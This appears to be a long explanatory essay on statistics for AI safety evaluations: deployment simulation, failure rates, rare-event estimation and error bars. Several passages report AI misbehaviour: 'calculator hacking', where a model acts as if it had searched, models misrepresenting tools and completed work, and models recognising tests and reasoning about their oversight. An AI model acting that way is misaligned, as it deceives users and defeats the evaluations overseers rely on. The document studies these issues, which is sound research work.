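OpenAI's usual safety tests include a set called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Because of this adversarial selection, failure rates on the set are very different from those in real use. GPT-5.4 failed 21 percent of the set's harassment prompts, but only 0.063 percent of its replies in real use contained harassment, about 330 times lower.

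Williams and colleagues tested whether a set like this could still show if a new model is better or worse than the last one. They looked at the 13 cases in which the real rate of a forbidden kind of content changed by at least 1.5-fold. The difficult prompts got the direction of the change right in 7 of these cases, and the simulation got it right in 12.

The two methods differed in five cases, all about extremism or violent wrongdoing. In three of them, every model had passed all the difficult prompts on extremism, so the test showed a tie, which the researchers counted as a miss. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. The misses are real, but they reflect a saturated category more than a general failure of difficult prompts. Extremism also occurs in only 0.1 to 4.6 of every 100,000 replies, so its measured changes are based on few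 examples. When small changes are also counted, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

To turn scores on difficult prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating three earlier models' test scores to their real rates, then read off a value for GPT-5.4. Three models provide little data for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. The simulation was closer in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected a programming error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

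Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, also selected conversations that showed signs of trouble, using language models to find those in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models, so they are useful for finding failures but not for estimating how often failures occur.

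### The 21-fold miss on calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automatic search found the behaviour, so the search could have alerted them before the real release. This is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers call the evidence limited.

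The simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast was for a drop of about 85%, and the rate instead more than tripled.

To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when model $X$ answers conversations from the deployment of model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for the real rate of $X$ after release. The error of the forecast then splits into two factors:

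$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so apart from chance it differs from 1 only if the simulated conditions differ from the real product. The second factor measures the effect of changes in what users talk about between the two deployments. Most of the error on calculator hacking came from the first factor. If the simulated conditions had matched the real product exactly, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

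Williams and colleagues suspect that the main reason was the software they ran the model through, which differed from the real product's, rather than how they sampled conversations. They have since changed that software. If a model's behaviour also depends on the tools it can use, those tools are part of the item, and copying the user's words exactly is not enough.

Agents make this harder, since a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A judge then saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 percent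 of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, once the simulating model could consult the original transcript, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only network services.

OpenAI reports 42 percent in a similar test for GPT-5.6 Sol, so this realism has to be measured again for each model. The company still uses the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

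### How the choice of items reveals a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in real use. To measure how recognisable different items are, Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in real conversations, simulated conversations and conventional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model is being overseen or scored.

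| Source of the items | Judged to be a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME, mathematics problems | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-Bench, software repairs | 100% | 29.1% |
| Tests for scheming | 100% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.0% |

Scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its instructions, and reward-hacking tests check whether it cheats to get a good score. Across all the conventional tests, the judge recognised between 98.9 and 100 percent of the transcripts.

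In its written reasoning, the judge mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". These are surface cues like the answer lengths in HaluEval, but they separate tests from real use instead of right answers from wrong ones. Designers introduce them by writing items in a style that users rarely use. A simulated deployment reuses messages that real users wrote, so a model can't use the wording of those messages to distinguish the simulation from real use. The 5 percent of real conversations that the judge mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

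Recognizing a test could affect a model's safety scores a good deal. A language model monitor read another model's reasoning and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly metagaming affected that model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, but only 0.08 in real conversations. Because the monitor based these ratings on the model's reasoning, they don't directly measure changes in behaviour.

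The averages also depend on how many runs each test contributes. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 26.8 percent of the scheming runs, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. But one of the 15 scheming tests supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 43.7 percent, while eight others had a rate of zero in the results that Williams and colleagues list separately. If every test counted equally, the average would be about 4.5 percent, which is a sixth of the pooled figure but still far above the rate in real use.

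The close match between real and simulated conversations supports only limited conclusions. The judge was asked whether it was looking at a test, and a model that recognises a test when asked may not think of it unprompted. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations from its own deployment. A new model would see earlier replies in an older model's style, which might reveal the simulation. The comparison also leaves out the Challenging Prompts, which might be just as hard for a model to identify as tests because they too come from real conversations. A realistic sample of everyday requests gives a model few opportunities for serious sabotage, so it can't replace the scheming tests, however recognisable those tests are.

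### A public substitute for private conversations

All these results come from a developer assessing its own method on data that outsiders can't see. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The same language model graded the simulated and the real replies. If it misses some kind of deception, it will miss it in both, and the forecast will look accurate. A close match therefore shows that the simulation predicts the grader's counts, which may differ from the true rates.

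Accounts written for the public are more favourable than the paper. OpenAI's announcement compares the simulation with the previous-rate baseline only for categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, and doesn't mention that the overall test failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the figures of 92 and 54 percent for predicting the direction of change, but omits the previous-rate baseline. The next release, GPT-5.5, did not provide a second check. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime to compare its forecasts fairly with the real rates.

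Outsiders can run a version of the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting the collectors publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with the real rates in ChatGPT. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9 percent of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to settle a close comparison.

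The post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models by adding OpenAI o3 and GPT-5, and tracked 19 categories, so its figures differ from the paper's. Outsiders usually can't read a model's hidden reasoning, which the graders otherwise use to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error on misaligned conduct rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the paper and from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold in the post. In the post, 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but can't show whether a release has doubled a risk.

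WildChat did worst on the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect most closely with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. That number is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6-fold for misaligned conduct, since six of the eight categories in that average are the agentic ones. The 37 may come from a different way of averaging, in which a few extreme errors dominate. There is better evidence that WildChat does worse on the agentic categories, because errors there were also significantly larger on a second measure designed for rare events. A plausible cause is that WildChat consists mostly of short chats with little tool use. In a subset of 10,000 conversations, about two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

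### Agreement with Petri's ranking

Sheahan and Carroll used that subset to compare 15 models from four developers. Because companies set different limits on acceptable content, Sheahan and Carroll gave GPT-5.4 Thinking no list of categories and asked it to flag any reply it judged misaligned.

They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, a tool Anthropic built to search for dangerous behaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight. Petri uses invented multi-turn conversations designed to provoke such behaviour, so its sampling is almost the opposite of a random draw from everyday chats. Yet for the 11 models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

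Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't claim to know which is right. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds in high-stakes situations. In that case, an evaluator could learn something from a random sample about dangers that hardly ever occur in it. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score largely reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. The agreement would then be weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour and would cast some doubt on what Petri's overall score measures.

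The rankings might also agree for less interesting reasons. Both methods show models improving over time, so a ranking by release date alone might match either of them fairly well, and the post doesn't report that baseline. Some points in the published Petri chart were also unlabelled, so Sheahan and Carroll had to infer from release dates which models they represented. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. One way to help separate these explanations would be to compare the WildChat ranking with Petri's results for individual behaviours, such as deception, among models released at about the same time.

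## Estimating failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample

A random sample of real conversations can measure failures that occur dozens of times per 100,000 replies. Much rarer failures usually don't appear in such a sample, so designers have to estimate how common they could still be.

### How much a sample without failures rules out

If a system fails on a share $p$ of the target population, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn items include at least one failure is

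$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies has a 9.5 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. But a product that sends a billion replies would produce about 100 such failures.

The chance of at least one failure is easy to confuse with the expected number of failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply to each. In a footnote, the paper treats the chance of at least one harmful reply in a day as equal to the expected number, which is one. The chance is actually 63 percent. A sample just large enough to contain one failure on average will therefore contain none more than a third of the time.

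To find the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set the chance of seeing no failure to 5 percent and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if 100,000 randomly drawn conversations contain no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.003 percent, or 30 per million. In their deployment simulation study, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in real use at or above roughly that rate. The rule assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to about 0.006 percent.

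Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes far more items than detecting it once. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million would take about 10 million runs. A sample that size would contain about 100 failures. The relative error of a plain estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures, or about 10% in this case.

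### Drawing more items from a risky group

Designers can do better if they know where failures are likely. Suppose a log holds 10 million conversations, of which 1 percent are risky, for example because the user mentions an overdose. The assistant fails on 1 percent of the risky conversations and 0.001 percent of the others. Its true failure rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00001 = 0.00011$$

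or 11 per 100,000. A plain random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 100 risky conversations. The standard error of its estimate is 10.5 per 100,000, almost as large as the rate itself, and it has a one-in-three chance of containing no failure.

If the designers instead draw 5,000 conversations from each group, each risky conversation has an inclusion probability of 1 in 20, and each of the others has one of 1 in 1,980. They can then weight each result by the inverse of its inclusion probability, a method called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. About 50 of the 5,000 risky conversations will fail, and each represents 20 conversations in the log, so the risky group contributes an estimated 1,000 failures in 10 million conversations, or 10 per 100,000. The other group contributes the remaining 1 per 100,000 on average.

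Without the weights, the designers would report 50 failures in 10,000 items, or about 500 per 100,000. That is 45 times the true rate.

With weights, the standard error depends on how many items $n_h$ come from each group:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

Here $W_h$ is the group's share of the population and $p_h$ its failure rate. Neyman allocation is the division of a fixed number of items that makes this error smallest. It gives each group a number of items proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, so a group gets more items if it is large or if its results vary more. In the example, about 24 percent of the items should be risky. (If some failures do more harm than others, and the designers want to estimate expected harm, they multiply each group's figure by the severity of its failures.)

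The table compares four ways to use 10,000 items. Rates and standard errors are per 100,000. The effective sample size is the size of a plain random sample that would be equally precise.

| Design | Risky items | Other items | Standard error | Effective sample size | Average rate without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | about 100 | about 9,900 | 10.5 | 10,000 | 11 |
| Even split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4.6 | 51,000 | 500 |
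| Neyman allocation | 2,412 | 7,588 | 4.1 | 65,000 | 242 |
| Nearly all risky | 9,900 | 100 | 31.3 | 1,100 | 990 |

The even split does almost as well as Neyman allocation and doesn't require the failure rates, which designers don't know in advance and would have to guess or estimate from a small pilot. The split in the last row goes too far. With only 100 items from the other group, a single failure there would stand for 99,000 conversations, and the estimate would be worse than one from a plain random sample.

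Another common formula for effective sample size uses only the weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This formula gave the earlier figure of 64 for the weighted prompts containing "kill". For the even split it gives about 5,100 rather than 51,000. The lower figure applies to quantities unrelated to the groups, such as average reply length, for which uneven weights only add noise. The higher figure applies to the failure rate, because the extra items come from the group where most failures occur. The same design can therefore improve one estimate and make another worse.

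In 95 percent of evenly split samples, the 5,000 ordinary conversations will contain no failure. The designers would then calculate a standard error of only about 1.4 instead of 4.6, because they would have no evidence that ordinary conversations ever fail. By the rule of three, those conversations could still have a failure rate as high as 0.06 percent, which would add 59 per 100,000 to the overall rate. Oversampling a risky group measures that group well but leaves fewer items for checking whether the rest is safe.

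### A judge study with extra ambiguous cases

Designers also oversample for reasons other than rarity, and their pooled results then need the same correction. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested language models that read a record of an AI agent's work and judge whether the agent complied with a written safety policy. They reworded the policy without changing its meaning and counted how often a judge's verdict flipped. One of their sources was the safety part of the ASSEBench benchmark, in which human annotators labelled each record under both a strict and a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues called a record ambiguous if the two labels differed.

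Only about 10 percent of ASSEBench's records are ambiguous, but Weng and colleagues drew 150 ambiguous and 150 clear ones to measure both. This design is sensible for comparing the two groups, but a flip rate pooled over all 300 items applies to a population in which half the cases are ambiguous.

Suppose a judge flips on 4 percent of clear records and 12 percent of ambiguous ones. The pooled rate would be 8 percent in the evenly split sample but 4.8 percent at ASSEBench's own mix, while the share of flips on clear records would rise from 25 to 75 percent. Weng and colleagues report that, under rewordings that preserved the meaning, 18 to 43 percent of all flips were on clear records, and they count these flips as plain measurement failures. If those percentages come from unweighted, evenly split samples, the share at ASSEBench's own mix would be higher, which would strengthen their criticism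 of the judges even if the overall flip rate were lower.

### Finding the inputs and replies that fail

Designers can't always name the risky group in advance, so Kim and colleagues had a program learn it. They used templates for school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each problem. Failures were concentrated in a few versions. On one template, 82 percent of failures by the small model gpt-oss-20b came from problems containing the fraction 2/7.

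The program begins with random versions, looks at which ones the model fails, and shifts its draws towards versions with similar values. If $P$ is the original distribution and $Q$ the one the program has learned, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where $f(x_i)$ is 1 if the model fails on version $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. This technique, called importance sampling, applies the idea of inverse-probability weights to single inputs instead of groups. It gives the right answer on average only if $Q$ is above zero wherever failures occur. Kim and colleagues therefore always mix in some draws from $P$. If a tenth of the draws come from $P$, for instance, no weight can exceed 10.

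In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. It also distinguished two models that both scored above 99.9 percent on one template, with failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent. But it has to find some failures before it can learn anything, and the researchers left out combinations of model and template where failures were too rare. A list of 100,000 versions of one problem is also much easier to search than everything people might write to an assistant.

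Angell and colleagues applied the technique to a model's replies instead of its inputs. A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone asks again, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing words partly at random, it gave at least one reply that an automatic judge rated harmful to 74 percent of the requests.

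That second figure depends heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would have a reply flagged as harmful, even for a model that never gave a harmful one. The same problem affects any estimate of a rare failure. In the example with a true rate of 11 per 100,000, the same judge would nearly double the estimate.

To avoid collecting 10,000 replies per request, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations so that harmful replies became more common. They weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered model. The results generally agreed with those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

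It also showed how much the wording of a single item can matter. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 in a thousand. Nobody could confirm the smaller number by direct sampling, so its exact value means little. But a benchmark with one wording of each request would miss such differences.

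### Estimating outputs between one in 100,000 and one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating probabilities too small for direct sampling. They used tiny language models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of tokens from Python code. The methods had to estimate how often a particular token was the model's most likely next token. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true rates and chose tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method then estimated those rates with only 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

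They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then weights them by how likely they were under the original distribution. It works only if the search finds such inputs.
- Activation extrapolation never looks for such an input. Its better version splits each recorded activation (the model's internal numbers just before it picks a token) into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

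Importance sampling gave better estimates on average than extrapolation, but the better version of extrapolation still beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton also see a need for methods that don't depend on searching for inputs. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of each code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

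These experiments differ greatly from a test of a chat assistant. Every input token was independent of the others, which is never true of real messages, and the behaviour was a single token, which a developer could block. Many estimates were also zero, and the error measure is undefined at zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice.

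Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to that adjustment and replace it with an error measure that accepts estimates of zero and lets the evaluator decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. On the same kind of small model, they found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high because the two parts of an activation are not really independent. Their own method, which moves towards the rare output in stages, had the smallest error on the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could do better because of its upward bias. This bias makes extrapolation cautious on average, but it doesn't guarantee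 that any single estimate is high enough.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), applies the staged approach to commercial models. The researchers estimated how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long response. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the responses to 1,000 random prompts had at least 878 tokens. The researchers varied the prompts behind those responses, keeping only variations that still reached 878 tokens, and found that a tenth of the new set reached 1,719. A tenth of the next set reached 8,118, and 33.5 percent of the last set reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability is the product of the four shares:

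$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335$$

This took 3,700 runs, and direct sampling would have found about one such response in the same number. The approach needs a scale that measures how close a response is to failure. Length provides one, but it is less clear how to measure how close a response is to helping with a poisoning.

The prompts were strings of word pieces generated from random numbers, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of those sent to Claude. Building the prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, the estimated probability was 54.5 percent with its own vocabulary and 0.9 percent with another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as rates in real use. The method can compare models on the same artificial population, but choosing that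 population is still a sampling decision.

### Extrapolating from near failures

A benchmark run with no failures can still provide information about how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this by a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to the query shows the behaviour being tested for. It then uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of queries to forecast the highest one in a much larger set.

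The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions. On a straight line, $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so $-\ln p$ halves. The line then predicts 1 in 100 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1 in 10 for the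 riskiest in 100,000. An evaluation of 1,000 queries would probably show no failure, even though the line predicts that a user will eventually send a query that often produces one.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the models' untuned versions. For most tests they used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other harmful reply. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of these forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of 10 of the true value. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

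A factor of 10 is a wide margin, and the average error was about 50-fold. The forecasts are more useful for warning that a failure will probably appear than for estimating its rate. In a smaller test with real sampled replies, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted three times out of four whether at least one query would elicit the behaviour more than half the time. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six.

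*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The scores have to stay close to the line up to the size of the deployment, and the evaluation set has to include the kinds of query that will produce the highest scores. If one kind of query occurs once in 100,000 messages and is far riskier than the rest, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, and the line will describe only the other queries.

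A test on toxic user prompts from WildChat measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In an example chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts of the highest score among 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. That extrapolation was only eightfold, so even a short extrapolation can be far too low.

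Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that a line through its highest scores on a small set also fits its highest scores on a large one. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. The improvement on the toxic prompts was much smaller, with a median of about threefold for one small model.

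Angell and colleagues combined the forecast with their estimates of how often each request elicits harm, and report that the combination accurately predicted the risk on unseen queries. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings to the evaluation set. The test was therefore easy, because nearly every unseen query was a rewording of one in the evaluation set, and the unseen set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set.

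### Situations that can't be drawn

Weights can correct for items that had a 1 in 1,980 chance of being sampled, but not for items that had no chance. The rule of three also puts no upper limit on the failure rate in situations that the sample could not have included.

Even a small gap in a log matters when the failure rate is low. Suppose a company's log omits 1 percent of its conversations, and the rest have a known failure rate of 11 per 100,000. The overall rate could be anywhere from about 11 per 100,000, if the missing conversations never fail, to about 1,011, if they always do. The upper figure is unlikely, but nothing in the log rules it out, and drawing ten times as many logged conversations would not narrow the range.

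Williams and colleagues left temporary chats and several other kinds of traffic out of OpenAI's deployment simulation. No log includes future situations, either. People find new uses for a more capable model, and attackers change their methods once the old ones stop working. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such changes, and their forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

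If designers can reach a missing group, even a small random sample from it helps. If the group makes up 1 percent of cases and a sample of 300 from it shows no failures, the upper bound on the group's failure rate is about 1 percent. The group would then add at most about 10 failures per 100,000 cases to the overall rate, compared with a possible 1,000 without the sample. If designers can't reach the group, they can exclude it from their claim and say so. They can also write test cases for it by hand, as in stress tests, but they couldn't estimate a failure rate from the results because nobody knows how likely each case is to occur.

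## Choosing the number of items and reporting the result

After choosing a population and a sampling scheme, a designer has to decide how many items to draw. With too few, luck can hide a real difference between two assistants or suggest one that doesn't exist. The number can be calculated with ordinary survey statistics, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts to language models.

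### The margin of error of one score

If a system passes a share $p$ of $n$ independently drawn items, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. For a system that scores 90 percent, the margin is 5.9 points with 100 items, 2.9 with 400 and 1.5 with 1,600, so halving it takes four times as many items. The formula breaks down near 0 and 100 percent. A system that passes 200 items out of 200 has a calculated standard error of zero, although by the rule of three it could still fail 1.5 percent of the time.

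### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A passes 90 percent of 500 items and model B passes 87 percent. If each model had received its own random set of items, the standard error of the difference would be 2.0 points, and the 3-point lead could easily be luck. If both answered the same items, the evaluator can ignore every item on which they agree. Write $b$ for the share of items that only A passes and $c$ for the share that only B passes. The difference is $b - c$, with standard error

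$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b$ at 5 percent and $c$ at 2 percent, the standard error is 1.2 points, and the interval for A's lead runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. Pairing helps because models tend to get the same items wrong.

The same quantities show how many items a comparison needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, the evaluator needs

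$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the difference on a single item. For the 3-point difference above, that gives about 600 shared items, or about 1,770 for each model if the sets are separate.

Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items, and recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. The calculation assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Under these assumptions, the variance of the difference is 1/12, not the 1/9 that Miller mistakenly uses, so 727 items would be enough. However, the calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows each model's exact chance of answering each item correctly. With only one sampled response per item, and the same spread and correlation, the evaluator needs about 3,600 items. A designer should therefore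 estimate $v$ from earlier results instead of relying on a round number.

### Items that share a source or template

These formulas assume independent items. If a designer makes 1,000 items from 40 templates, a model that fails one version of a template will often fail the others too. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of items in the same group:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{i \neq j \in g}(s_i - \bar{s})(s_j - \bar{s})$$

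Here $s_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score, and $g$ runs over the groups. When every group has $m$ items and scores within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the extra term multiplies the variance by about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 40 templates, 25 versions of each, and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 8.2, so the 1,000 items give about as much precision as 122 independent ones. Adding another 1,000 items would raise that number to about 127 if they were 25 more versions of each template, and to about 244 if they were 25 versions each of 40 new templates.

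Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models on three existing benchmarks. The last column follows from the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE relative to plain SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (translated maths problems) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
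| RACE-H (reading exams) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. A report therefore needs to state the number of groups as well as the number of items.

### Accuracy on fixed items and on a wider population

An interval also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to them. The document is AI 800-3 in a series from NIST, the US standards institute.

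Only the randomness of the model's responses makes benchmark accuracy uncertain. Generalized accuracy also depends on which items the designers happened to draw. If $V$ is the variance of the model's pass rate between items, $E$ is the average variance of its responses to the same item, and evaluators collect $K$ responses to each, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{E}{Kn}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{V + E/K}{n}}$$

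If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in one of Miller's examples, $V$ is 1/12 and $E$ is 1/6. The standard errors, in points, are then:

| Design | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 response each | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 200 items, 10 responses each | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 200 items, unlimited responses | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 items, 1 response each | 0.9 | 1.1 |

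The second and fourth designs both use 2,000 responses, but the one with more items has half the error for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, points out.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each item. It gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It also shows where extra questions or repeated responses would help. The AI models averaged about 83 percent on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, their responses to the same question were more consistent, but their performance varied more between questions. More questions would therefore help most on the table task, and repeated responses would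 help more on the fallacy task.

Neither interval accounts for bias in how the designers chose the items. "Similar" items here means items like those in the benchmark, which may differ from the target population. Only about one in six published benchmarks draws any items at random.

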